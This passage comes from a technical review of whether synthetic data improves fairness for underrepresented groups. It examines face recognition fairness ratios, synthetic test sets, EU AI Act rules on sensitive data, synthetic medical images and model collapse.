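Another of their experiments separates the two properties more clearly. They used Flux.2, a general text-to-image model, to generate 1,000 faces, first with a generic prompt and then with prompts that cycled through demographic descriptions. The balanced prompts made the demographic labels much more even, cutting the divergence from 0.891 to 0.101. But the faces became slightly more alike, as the average distance between each face and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.257 to 0.201. ID-Flow did far better on both measures, with a divergence of 0.037 and an average distance of 0.751.

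### A fairness ratio with a ceiling

For the recognition test, Karpukhin and colleagues generated a separate set of 500,000 images, with 50 images of each of 10,000 people. They compared a network trained on these images with networks trained on two other synthetic datasets, Vec2Face and HyperFace. For each network, they set the threshold so that the false match rate over all test pairs was 0.1%. They then divided each racial group's false non-match rate (FNMR), or miss rate, by the rate for everyone:

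$$\text{ratio}_g = \frac{\mathrm{FNMR}_g}{\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}}}.$$

A ratio of 1.2 means that the network misses genuine pairs from that group 20% more often than it misses genuine pairs in general. This is a different skewed error ratio from the one that Atzori and colleagues defined, which compares the worst group with the best. The table gives the highest ratio of any racial group, averaged over five standard tests, beside the average accuracy on the same tests:

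| Training data | Accuracy | Highest racial ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SynthFaces | 76.4% | 1.097 |
| HyperFace | 88.4% | 1.280 |
| Vec2Face | 93.5% | 1.531 |

The least accurate network has the best ratio and the most accurate one has the worst. Some of this may be pure arithmetic. No group's miss rate can exceed 100%, so

$$\text{ratio}_g \le \frac{1}{\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}}}.$$

If a system misses 90% of all genuine pairs, a group's ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11, even if the system misses every pair from that group. If the system misses only 5% of genuine pairs, the ratio could be as high as 20. The 90% is an illustration, because Karpukhin and colleagues don't appear to report the overall miss rate, which readers need to interpret the ratio.

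Their accuracy figures do allow a rough lower limit on it. If half the test pairs are genuine, accuracy is the average of two shares: the genuine pairs that the network accepts and the other pairs that it rejects. At the strict threshold, the network rejects 99.9% of the other pairs, so its accuracy there is $(1 - \mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}} + 0.999)/2$. That can't be higher than $A$, its accuracy at the best threshold, which gives

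$$\mathrm{FNMR}_{\text{all}} \ge 1.999 - 2A.$$

On CPLFW, a test with large differences in pose, the SynthFaces network was 67.9% accurate, so it must have missed at least about 64% of genuine pairs at the strict threshold. No group's ratio could therefore have exceeded 1.56. For the Vec2Face network, which was 87.7% accurate, the same calculation rules out only ratios above 4.1. The reported SynthFaces ratio on this test was 1.003, which is about what a network would score if it treated every race alike or if it missed 99% of genuine pairs in every group.

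A ratio near 1 can also hide a large difference in how often the system works. If it misses 90% of genuine pairs overall and 95% in one group, the group's ratio is 1.06, but the system recognises members of that group only 5% of the time, half the overall rate.

Chance also tends to worsen the fairness scores of accurate networks. In most of the five tests, fewer than 1% of the pairs show Southeast Asian faces. Suppose a group has 24 genuine pairs. If a network misses 2% of pairs overall, one miss in this group gives it a ratio of 2.1. If the network misses 90% overall, one extra miss changes the ratio by just 0.05. Since the score is the highest ratio of any group, small groups will often inflate it for an accurate network, unless the researchers excluded them. Vec2Face's worst score, 2.217, came on the test where it was 99.3% accurate.

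Balanced Faces in the Wild, a test with equal numbers for four racial groups and two genders, avoids the problem of tiny groups. The highest ratios on this test were 1.011 for SynthFaces, 1.057 for Vec2Face and 1.101 for HyperFace, so SynthFaces still came first, but by a much smaller margin. It also had the smallest difference in accuracy between groups, at 4.3 points, compared with 8.7 for Vec2Face and 6.8 for HyperFace. That measure has a similar weakness, because the differences shrink as a network gets closer to random guessing, where every group scores 50%.

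Karpukhin and colleagues describe the improvement from 1.531 to 1.097 as a 40% reduction, but it is 28%. They may have calculated how much higher Vec2Face's ratio is than their own, which is 40%.

The networks also differ in depth as well as training data. The SynthFaces network has 100 layers and the Vec2Face network has 50. The paper's main text suggests that training on balanced data may have lowered the SynthFaces network's accuracy, but an appendix attributes the low accuracy to an "earlier training stage". If the appendix is right, the experiment compares a partly trained network with finished ones, and the ratios could change with further training.

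The balanced data may still have made the network fairer. To find out, researchers would have to report the false non-match rate and false match rate at the chosen threshold, both for each group and overall, along with the number of test pairs per group. Each group's false match rate matters because the threshold fixes only the overall rate, so a network could mistake two strangers for the same person ten times as often in one group as in another without affecting this ratio. Readers could use the reported rates to calculate any ratio and to see how high the error rates are for the worst-served group. Training the same architecture to completion on balanced and unbalanced versions of one dataset would then isolate the effect of the balance.

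### Synthetic faces as a test set

The experiments described so far tested models on real photographs. In another experiment, Karpukhin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on synthetic faces to identify people's gender, race and age, then tested it on synthetic faces of the same kind. Its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.7%, and the average accuracy gap between demographic groups shrank from 17.6 to 13.8 percentage points. These gains may not carry over to real photographs, because the model could have learned how this generator depicts each group.

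With synthetic test faces, researchers can change one attribute and hold the others roughly constant. In photographs collected from the web, race is correlated with lighting, pose, age and image quality, so a higher error rate for one group may come from worse pictures. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) built a synthetic test in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. They made six versions of each of 100 generated faces, covering men and women who looked white, Black or East Asian. They then varied the pose, lighting, expression and age of every version, which gave 10,200 images and 48,000 pairs.

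Nobody knows for certain whether two synthetic images show the same person, because neither shows a real person. Suppose the generator changes the shape of the nose when it ages a Black face but not when it ages a white face. It would then be reasonable for a recognition system to classify the aged Black face as a different person. The test would still count this as an error, so the generator's fault would look like racial bias in the recognition system.

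Liang and colleagues dealt with this by having nine annotators judge each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores, averaged the other five and used the result as the correct answer. Other annotators rated single images for skin colour, gender, age, expression and realism, and the researchers left out pairs with faces that looked too artificial. In all, the researchers collected 555,000 judgements. The annotators mostly agreed with the intended identities but disagreed on a significant number of pairs, so a test that relied on the generator's labels would have contained many wrong answers.

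The three public face recognition models tested all made the fewest errors on white men and women. When the pose changed, one of them did much worse on Black women than on any other group. When age changed, all three did worst on Black men. Changes in lighting produced smaller differences between groups.

Human annotators are an imperfect standard, though. People recognise faces from their own ethnic group more easily than other faces, and Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. They saw no sign of this bias in the judgements, which is reassuring but indirect evidence. The best recognition systems also outperform human experts, so when a system and the annotators disagree, the system may be right. The researchers didn't repeat the exercise with photographs of real people, which would have shown how far their annotators could be trusted.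 Without that check, the test is more reliable for showing that pose or age affects some groups more than others than for estimating the error rates those groups would face in practice.

### Synthetic test records for small groups

Tables of records pose a different problem for testing, because a small group may have only a handful of rows in the test set. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes 3S Testing, which fits a generator (CTGAN in most experiments) to the real test set, produces many synthetic members of each group, and measures the prediction model's accuracy on them.

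The method was tested on five medical and financial datasets by comparing its estimates with accuracy on a much larger set of real records. For small groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, its estimates were off by an average of 11.90 (apparently percentage points) with synthetic records and 20.29 with the real test set alone.

A generator fitted to the test set can give a better estimate of a model's accuracy on a small group than the test set itself, even though its output contains no new information, because the usual estimate uses only that group's rows. With ten rows, the measured accuracy of a model that is really 80% accurate will typically be off by about 13 points. The generator also draws on the other groups' rows. If the outcome depends on the other columns in much the same way across groups, the resulting estimate is less noisy and only slightly biased.

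The method is likely to fail when a small group's outcomes follow a different pattern from the majority's, which is when an auditor most needs it. Suppose a drug protects most patients but harms members of group B. A prediction model that has learned the majority's pattern will be wrong about group B. A generator that has learned the same pattern will produce group B patients whom the drug protects, so the model will score well on them. CTGAN is a particular concern because it erased much of the relationship between age and death in the simulations by Decruyenaere and colleagues.

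Van Breugel and colleagues try to measure the generator's unreliability by training several copies from different random starting points and checking how much their answers differ. With five or ten copies, the resulting intervals were narrower than those from the usual methods and contained the true accuracy more often. But all the copies are trained on the same test records, so they could all give similar wrong answers if those records are unusual. The researchers warn that the method may fail when a group has only a handful of samples. An average error of about 12 points is much better than 20 but still too large to tell whether a 5-point gap between two groups is real.

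Outside information helped much more. In one experiment, the researchers used American cancer records to predict how accurate several models would be on British patients. They took a few characteristics of the British patients, such as age, and had the generator fill in the rest from patterns in the American records. Their predictions of accuracy were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.258 when they used the American test set alone. They could confirm this only because they had real British records with known outcomes.

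### The circular validation problem

Kulynych and colleagues describe this dependence on real records as circular, because developers turn to synthetic data when real data from the target population are scarce, but need real data from that same population to find out whether the synthetic data helped. In their example, a hospital adds synthetic patients from a pre-trained generator, and its model improves in internal tests. At another hospital with different patients, the synthetic data might not help or might even make the model worse, and the developer couldn't know beforehand.

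If the same generator produces both the training and the test records, its mistakes will appear in both, and the model will score higher by learning them.

Kulynych and colleagues see a solution for many projects, because checking a model takes less data than training one. A developer might have hundreds of real cases, too few for training but enough for validation. Suppose a hospital has 200 group B patients who returned as emergencies and tests two models on all of them. The model trained with synthetic records flags 20 patients whom the original model missed, and misses 6 whom the original flagged. It therefore catches 14 more patients overall, a gain of 7 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 2 to 12 points. The estimate is this precise because the 174 patients on whom the models agree add almost nothing to the uncertainty.

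Even so, a few hundred records may not be enough when the outcome is uncommon. If 20% of group B patients return, finding 200 who did takes about 1,000 patients. The hospital in the running example has only 20 returning patients in group B. If it sets aside half of its group B records for testing, each returning patient in the test set shifts the measured share by 10 points, and only half the group's records remain for training. This hospital should probably spend any new money first on collecting records from real group B patients for a test set, even if it also generates synthetic ones for training.

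### Diversity-washing and the rules on sensitive data

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, use the term *diversity-washing* for the risk that a developer will answer a justified complaint about who is missing from a dataset by adding synthetic people. The dataset then looks representative, which can benefit the company that owns it even if nobody checks the result on real people. The technology gains legitimacy although it may work no better for the missing group.

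One of their examples comes from a project in which one of them built synthetic faces to evaluate recognition systems. The commercial tool had a setting for race, which they set to random. The first batch had equal numbers of men and women and looked diverse at a glance, but most of the faces were white because the software had few or no variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women.

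Their other example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 synthetic people built from scans of 511 real ones. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of Black women. Every Black man in the dataset is therefore a variation on those 30 faces, with hair, clothing and expressions that the developers chose. DigiFace, from the previous section, was also built from 511 scans. If they are the same scans, as the number suggests, skewed source data could help explain its lower accuracy on African faces after all.

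Whitney and Norman also worry about consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on data that they collected deceptively. Enforcing such an order means tracing which data went into which model, and synthetic data makes this harder. SynthFaces is a small-scale example. Its people don't exist, but ID-Flow learned from the vectors of real faces, some taken from the internet. Karpukhin and colleagues checked that the new people aren't close copies of the real ones, but they acknowledge that this doesn't formally guarantee privacy.

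The original wording of Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exceptionally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. This permission applied only if the task "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rule in Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The condition about synthetic data is unchanged, but the permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, which can shut some groups out of public services. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by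 the law firm Orrick, the same reform postponed many obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

Under this condition, Article 4a would not permit a developer to use real people's sensitive data to find and correct a system's bias if balanced synthetic records could do both. A developer who overrates synthetic data, perhaps because of even labels or a low error ratio, could therefore end up without the real records needed to discover the mistake. The word "effectively" in the condition should prevent this in most cases, since a developer can hardly claim to have corrected a bias without measuring it on real members of the group.

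Other conditions limit how much the permission can ease a shortage. The developer must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias and may not share them with anyone else, so two hospitals apparently couldn't use Article 4a to pool their group B records. The developer must also document why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not work. The need for a real test set is probably the best reason to give.

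## Adding synthetic medical images for small patient groups

Medical imaging provides the most favourable evidence that synthetic data can help groups with few training examples. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained classifiers partly or wholly on synthetic images and tested them on real patients, including some from hospitals and countries that had supplied no labelled training images. The classifiers became more accurate, and the gaps between groups mostly shrank. These gains have several possible causes, which the experiments only partly separate.

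### How a generator receives a diagnosis and a group

Ktena and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. At each training step, the software mixes a real image with random noise $\epsilon$ to give a noisy image $x_t$, where $t$ sets the amount of noise. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and a condition $c$, such as "woman with fluid in the lungs" turned into numbers, and estimates the noise. Training minimises

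$$\bigl\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. Fluid changes how lungs look, so the network makes better estimates if it uses the condition. To produce a new image, the developer starts from pure noise, chooses $c$, and has the network remove the noise in small steps.

Developers usually strengthen the condition. They blank it out in some training steps, so that the network also learns to remove noise without it, and then generate images with

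$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

With $w = 1$, this is the ordinary estimate. Medical generators often use a $w$ of about 7, which multiplies the difference the condition makes by that amount. The images become clearer examples of the disease, but they may also exaggerate the group's features.

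The blank condition also lets a generator learn from images without diagnostic labels. It can learn how the disease looks from one hospital's labelled images and how a second hospital's images look from that hospital's unlabelled ones, then produce images of the disease in the second hospital's style.

### Gains in three kinds of image

Ktena and colleagues ran their tests on tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. The gains in the table are relative to a baseline without augmentation, so a rise from 50% to 60% would count as a 20% gain.

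| Images | Labelled data | Extra unlabelled data for the generator | Synthetic share of classifier training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue | 302,436 patches from three hospitals | 1.8 million patches from the same hospitals | 50% | 48.5% in accuracy at a new hospital |
| Chest X-rays | 201,055 images from one collection | None | 100% | 5.2% in average AUC on another collection |
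| Skin photographs | Cases from Hawaii and California | Photographs from Australia and Colombia, among others | 75% | 27.3% in high-risk cases found in the US, 63.5% in Australia |

The tissue classifiers were trained to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The colour of stained tissue varies between hospitals, so a classifier trained on images from only one hospital makes more mistakes on images from others. The 48.5% gain came from combining synthetic images with random colour changes, a standard technique. That was only 3.2% better than colour changes alone, which must therefore have improved accuracy by about 44%. Synthetic images helped more when two of the three training hospitals had few labelled patches.

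In the second collection of chest X-rays, the AUC gap between men and women fell by 44.6%, or 0.031, which implies a drop from about 0.07 to 0.04. The gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups fell by 31.7%, but only the original collection had the race labels needed to measure this.

For the skin photographs, the researchers removed cases until the training set contained at most 100 from men, the scarcer sex. They then measured how many cases of three kinds of skin cancer the classifier found. In the Australian photographs, where men were the majority, adding synthetic images reduced the gap between the sexes to less than a seventh of its original size. Showing the classifier the real photographs of men more often improved results only slightly.

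### Possible causes of the gains

Kulynych and colleagues present this work as a success of external augmentation. They attribute the success to unlabelled images from the places where the classifier would be used, which gave the generator information about the target population. This is plausible for the skin photographs, since the generator's training data included Australian patients and the baseline classifier's did not. However, the researchers report no comparison with a classifier that used the same unlabelled photographs without a generator, for instance by first training to recognise altered versions of the same photograph. They would have needed such a comparison to test their explanation.

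The explanation doesn't fit the chest X-rays, where the generator saw no images from the second collection. The researchers also conditioned it only on diagnosis, not on sex or race, so they didn't balance the groups. Regularisation is therefore the most likely cause. A classifier trained entirely on generated X-rays did better than one trained on the real X-rays used to produce them, much as a network trained on VariFace's synthetic faces did better than one trained on the original photographs. The generator had one small advantage, because it also learned from X-rays with uncertain diagnoses, which the classifier's training left out.

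### Balanced COVID-19 scans

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, deliberately balanced the groups. Their classifiers distinguished COVID-19 from normal lungs in chest CT slices from the public dataset COVIDx-CT-3A. The researchers divided patients into ten groups by sex and five age bands. To generate images, they further trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model, on CT slices with prompts giving age, sex and diagnosis.

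They scored each cell by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count correct positive and negative results, and $FP$ and $FN$ count false ones. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one that guesses. If a classifier finds 90 of 100 infected slices and clears 80 of 100 normal ones, its MCC is 0.70. Unlike accuracy, it gives no credit for calling everyone healthy in a cell where few people are ill.

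| Training data | Mean MCC over cells | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Balanced subset of the real slices | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| All real slices mixed with 40,000 balanced synthetic ones | 0.852 | 0.33 |
| 500 real slices mixed with the same 40,000 | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| The same 40,000 first, then 585 real slices | 0.805 | 0.524 |

Adding synthetic slices to the full dataset nearly doubled the score in the worst cell and also raised the mean, so this was not levelling down. However, the worst-cell scores may depend on very few patients, and the paper's error ranges cover differences between training runs but not the choice of patients.

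The mixture outperformed the full real dataset only when it contained about 20,000 real slices or more. With 500, real slices made up about 1% of the training data, so the classifier mostly learned from the generator's version of a CT scan, including its errors. With all 58,499, they made up 59% and could correct those errors. The last row of the table supports this explanation. When the classifier was trained on the synthetic slices first, the real slices influenced it last, and 585 of them were enough.

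Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the synthetic slices did harm when there were only 500 real ones, but they compared the results with those of classifiers trained on far more real data. None of their 22 training set-ups used 500 real slices alone, so adding synthetic slices may have helped even with so few real ones.

### The real patients behind the generator

The generator was trained on 62,829 other real slices from 644 patients, none of whom were among the 588 patients in the classifier's training set. The experiment is therefore external augmentation. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the result with 585 real slices as a hundredfold reduction in real data. That result used 63,414 real slices if the generator's training data is included, which is more than the baseline used, and all of them had diagnoses.

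The researchers also appear to have tested these classifiers on the same slices that trained the generator, judging by the paper's description of its data splits. If so, the synthetic slices could have passed on features of the test patients to the classifiers, which would inflate every result that used synthetic data.

The table lists the comparisons that would separate the possible causes, and whether the researchers ran them:

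| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Ibrahim and colleagues | Ktena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Give the classifier the generator's extra real images directly | Not run | Not run |
| Reweighting | Count scarce groups' real images more, without a generator | Only a smaller balanced subset | Run for skin photographs, with slight gains |
| Regularisation | Fit the generator only to the classifier's own images | Not run | Nearly the case for chest X-rays, with clear gains |

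The balanced subset of real slices is a weak control for reweighting because it discards data, but another comparison in the paper helps. The researchers also trained classifiers first on 58,499 synthetic slices that matched the real data's mix of patients, and then on real slices. These classifiers scored about 0.12 lower than those trained first on balanced synthetic slices, and never caught up with those trained on the full real dataset. The same generator produced both synthetic sets, so both carried whatever it had learned from the extra patients, including any leak from the test set. The balance of the synthetic slices must therefore have mattered, because the extra patients alone can't explain the gain.

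It is less clear which kind of balancing helped, because the balanced set had equal numbers of infected and normal slices in every cell, as well as equal numbers of each sex and age band. A separate classifier recognised the requested age band in only 33% to 37% of the synthetic slices, where guessing would give 20%. It recognised the requested sex in about 85%, and another classifier separated infected from normal slices almost perfectly. Unless the age classifier is equally poor on real scans, the ages were balanced mostly in the prompts rather than in the images. Much of the gain may have come from balancing the diagnoses, which ordinary weighting of the training examples could also do.

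### When generator and classifier share their patients

A large chest X-ray experiment comes closer to isolating regularisation. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, trained their generator, RoentGen-v2, and their classifiers on essentially the same hospital collection, MIMIC-CXR. They generated 565,154 X-rays with roughly balanced groups. For Asian patients, they turned 2,452 real X-rays into 97,903 synthetic ones. The table gives average AUC over several diagnoses:

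| Test collection | Real only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, same hospital | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |

Mixing synthetic X-rays with real ones didn't help at the original hospital, but it did help in three of four outside collections, including PadChest. Training on the synthetic X-rays first, then the real ones, helped in all three collections shown. Across datasets, this order also reduced the gap between groups in underdiagnosis (when a model calls a sick patient healthy) by 19.3%.

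These results suggest that synthetic images can help even when the generator learns from the same patients as the classifier, mainly by making the classifier less dependent on one hospital's images. Regularisation may not be the only cause of the improvement, however. The generator started from Stable Diffusion and learned from radiologists' written conclusions, which may have described details missing from the list of diagnoses given to the classifiers.

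The order of training made a similar difference in a second paper from the COVID-19 team, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*. With X-rays from their new generator, CompDiff, training on synthetic images first gave an AUC of 0.859 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.784 on CheXpert, compared with 0.847 and 0.753 for mixing them with real images.

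Other recent results are less favourable. *FairGen* (2026) combines balanced synthetic images with reweighting of the classifier's training, so it is unclear which of the two causes the gains. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026), mixing synthetic scans into the training data of classifiers for blood clots in the lungs lowered AUC slightly on one dataset and more on another. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) tested images from Nano Banana, a general image generator. Classifiers trained on these images did not consistently give better-calibrated risks or higher net benefit than classifiers trained on real images.

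### Skin tone

If most melanoma photographs in a training set show light skin, a classifier may learn to associate melanoma with light skin and miss it on dark skin. A generator that controls skin colour separately from disease could supply the missing images of melanoma on dark skin. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) describes an earlier generator, DermGAN, that controls skin colour and the size and location of the skin problem.

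Ktena and colleagues tested adding synthetic photographs to an American training set that they made progressively more skewed by skin tone. They report that the synthetic photographs improved fairness across skin tones or left it unchanged. But the Australian and Colombian photographs had no skin tone labels, so the researchers could check fairness only on patients like those in the training set. The six-category Fitzpatrick scale they used is also less accurate for darker skin, so the labels are more likely to be wrong for the patients the synthetic images are most meant to help.

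Dermatologists also examined 488 of the synthetic photographs and judged only half good enough to diagnose. In that half, their first diagnosis matched the disease the image was meant to show 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% agreement among dermatologists on real photographs. The usable photographs therefore seem to show the right diseases, but the researchers don't break this result down by skin tone.

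The synthetic photographs also tend to show typical cases. Clinicians had confidently labelled only five of more than 15,000 real photographs as melanoma, whereas the generator could produce many clear examples. Clear examples may teach a classifier the main signs of a disease without preparing it for difficult cases. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026), classifiers trained on real images recognised hand-picked synthetic images more easily than comparable real ones, and adding synthetic images to the training set brought limited gains.

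### Synthetic patients in the test set

The generators can also enlarge the test set for a small group. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this in both papers. The CompDiff paper gives the cleaner test because it held 28,174 real X-rays out of training for both the generator and the classifier. These X-rays provided a reference value for the classifier's AUC in each combination of age, sex and race.

In the nine rarest combinations, a small real test set had only 6 to 47 X-rays per combination, and its AUC estimates were off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.023 for estimates from CompDiff's synthetic patients. In the nine most common combinations, the real test set was more accurate, with an average error of 0.010 against 0.038. This agrees with 3S Testing's results on tabular data. The researchers tested only one classifier, and they needed the large real reference set to check the synthetic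 estimates.

### Missing disease signs and new shortcuts

A synthetic X-ray can look real without showing the disease in its label. In the CompDiff paper, Ibrahim and colleagues removed 16 rare combinations of age, sex and race from the generators' training data, eight at a time, and asked for X-rays of exactly those patients. Two radiologists, who didn't know which images were real, scored how real each one looked and how well it matched the written diagnosis:

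| Source | Realism, 1 to 5 | Match with diagnosis, −2 to +2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 |

FairDiffusion, a generator whose training adjusts the weight of each group, produced images that looked almost as real as CompDiff's, but their average match score was close to zero. Individual scores varied so widely that the average must include many good matches and many bad ones. The real X-rays didn't score very high either, so some of the mismatch probably comes from the reports or the scoring, though there were only 12 real X-rays. A mismatch can make an image's label wrong, as when an X-ray generated for a patient with a lung tumour shows no tumour.

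RoentGen-v2's images also show race more clearly than real X-rays do, and disease less clearly. Moroianu and colleagues applied classifiers trained on real X-rays to both kinds of image. The race classifier was right for 95% of real images and 98% of synthetic ones, while the average AUC for disease was 0.88 on real images and 0.81 on synthetic ones. The researchers then discarded synthetic images whose predicted sex, race or age didn't match the prompt, and race mismatches accounted for nearly all the discarded images. They made no similar check for disease, so the filter probably strengthened the racial cues further.

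Those cues may have nothing to do with patients' bodies. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a race classifier may rely on traces of the hospital, the scanner or the way patients were treated, and a generator can reproduce these too. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease classifiers use demographic features as shortcuts. Removing the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like that used in training, but the improvement didn't carry over to new settings. Moroianu and colleagues reduced the danger by generating images of each diagnosis for every combination of sex and race, so race doesn't help predict disease within the synthetic images.

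A classifier can use signs that an image is synthetic as a shortcut. Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Simplicity*, trained a classifier to distinguish two standard ultrasound views of the heart, one showing two chambers and the other four. When all the two-chamber training images were real and all the four-chamber ones were synthetic, the classifier got almost every real four-chamber image wrong. It had learned to tell real images from synthetic ones instead of recognizing the anatomy. The same could happen if a hospital added synthetic images only of sick patients from a small group.

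The problem disappeared when each view had about the same proportion of synthetic images. A developer can usually match the proportions across diagnoses, but not for a very small group. In Moroianu and colleagues' combined data, about 98% of the X-rays of Asian patients were synthetic, compared with 78% for white patients.

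## Model collapse and the loss of small groups over repeated training

In the combined collection of chest X-rays that Moroianu and colleagues built, about 98% of the X-rays of Asian patients were synthetic. If another team trained a new generator on that collection, almost all of its examples of Asian patients would come from the first generator, and a third team could then build on the second team's images. Repeated training of this kind can cause model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare content and then quality. Small groups are rare content, so adding synthetic images to make up for their scarcity could eventually remove them from the generated data.

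### How rare content disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in its data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

They trace the process to three errors that build up from one generation of models to the next. The main one comes from finite sampling, since a limited number of generated examples can miss rare cases by chance. Models are also limited in what they can represent. For example, a model that fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks will put many people in the gap between the peaks, where the data had few. Training is also imperfect, so even a flexible model with unlimited data may settle on a wrong answer.

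Finite sampling alone can remove a group. Suppose a generator reproduces the proportions of its training data perfectly, a group makes up 1% of that data, and the developer generates 100 records. The chance that none of them belongs to the group is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, a generator trained on those 100 records will never produce a member of the group. If the group survives, it can be lost the same way in the next generation.

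When each generation's data replaces the last, a group that starts at 1% of the data has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. Each sample reproduces the previous share on average, so the group's expected share stays at 1%. But the shares stop changing permanently only when everyone in the data belongs to one group, so the group's final share is either 0% or 100%. For the average to be 1%, the group must disappear 99 times in 100 and take over completely the other time.

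Larger samples slow this down considerably. The hospital's table has 10,000 records, 100 of them from group B, and the chance of losing all 100 in one round is practically zero. Gene variants disappear from small populations by the same process, and the standard approximation from genetics puts the average time until only one group remains at about 1,100 rounds. Small subgroups can disappear much sooner. If the table contains four group B patients over 75 with diabetes, even a perfect generator has about a 2% chance of dropping that combination in the first round and about a 50% chance of losing it within ten. After ten rounds, group B would probably still have between 70 and 130 rows, so a count by group wouldn't reveal the loss.

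Shumailov and colleagues also proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the curve's width shrinks to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that biased estimates speed up the collapse.

To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 34. Each later generation was trained on text that the previous one had generated. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when no real text was kept, but only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

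"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" argues that collapse threatens fairness because rare events often concern marginalised groups. But its experiments measured average perplexity and didn't test how the models treated any group.

### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers rarely discard their old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and had each generation write as much text as the original collection contained. When the new text replaced the old, error on stories like the originals rose with each generation. When the new text was added to the old, error stayed level or fell. Adding text also gives later models more to learn from, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with as much purely synthetic text as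 the accumulated collection contained. The models still got worse, though more slowly, which means that both keeping the old data and having more data matter. A diffusion model for molecules gave similar results.

For linear regression, they proved that accumulation keeps the error bounded. If $E_1$ is the average error of the first model, replacement gives an error of $nE_1$ after $n$ generations. Accumulation gives, in the simplest case,

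$$E_1\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1.$$

The $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its random error moves the fit by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that accumulation prevents collapse in practically every run, not just on average.

By the same arithmetic, a group's share of the data stays nearly stable if the generator has no systematic error. If the hospital adds 10,000 perfectly generated records in every round and keeps all earlier records, group B's share will usually stay within about 0.1 percentage points of 1%, no matter how many rounds follow.

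But a generator may produce too few members of a small group every time. Suppose group B's share of the output is always a fifth lower than its share of the training data:

| Rounds | Group B's share if new data replaces old | Group B's share if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.80% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.66% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.43% |

Keeping the real records and adding synthetic ones each round slows the loss of small groups but does not stop it. The 100 real patients stay in the dataset, but their share of it shrinks. The generator error behind this loss is plausible, since Andrey and colleagues found that generators reproduce small groups less faithfully than large ones.

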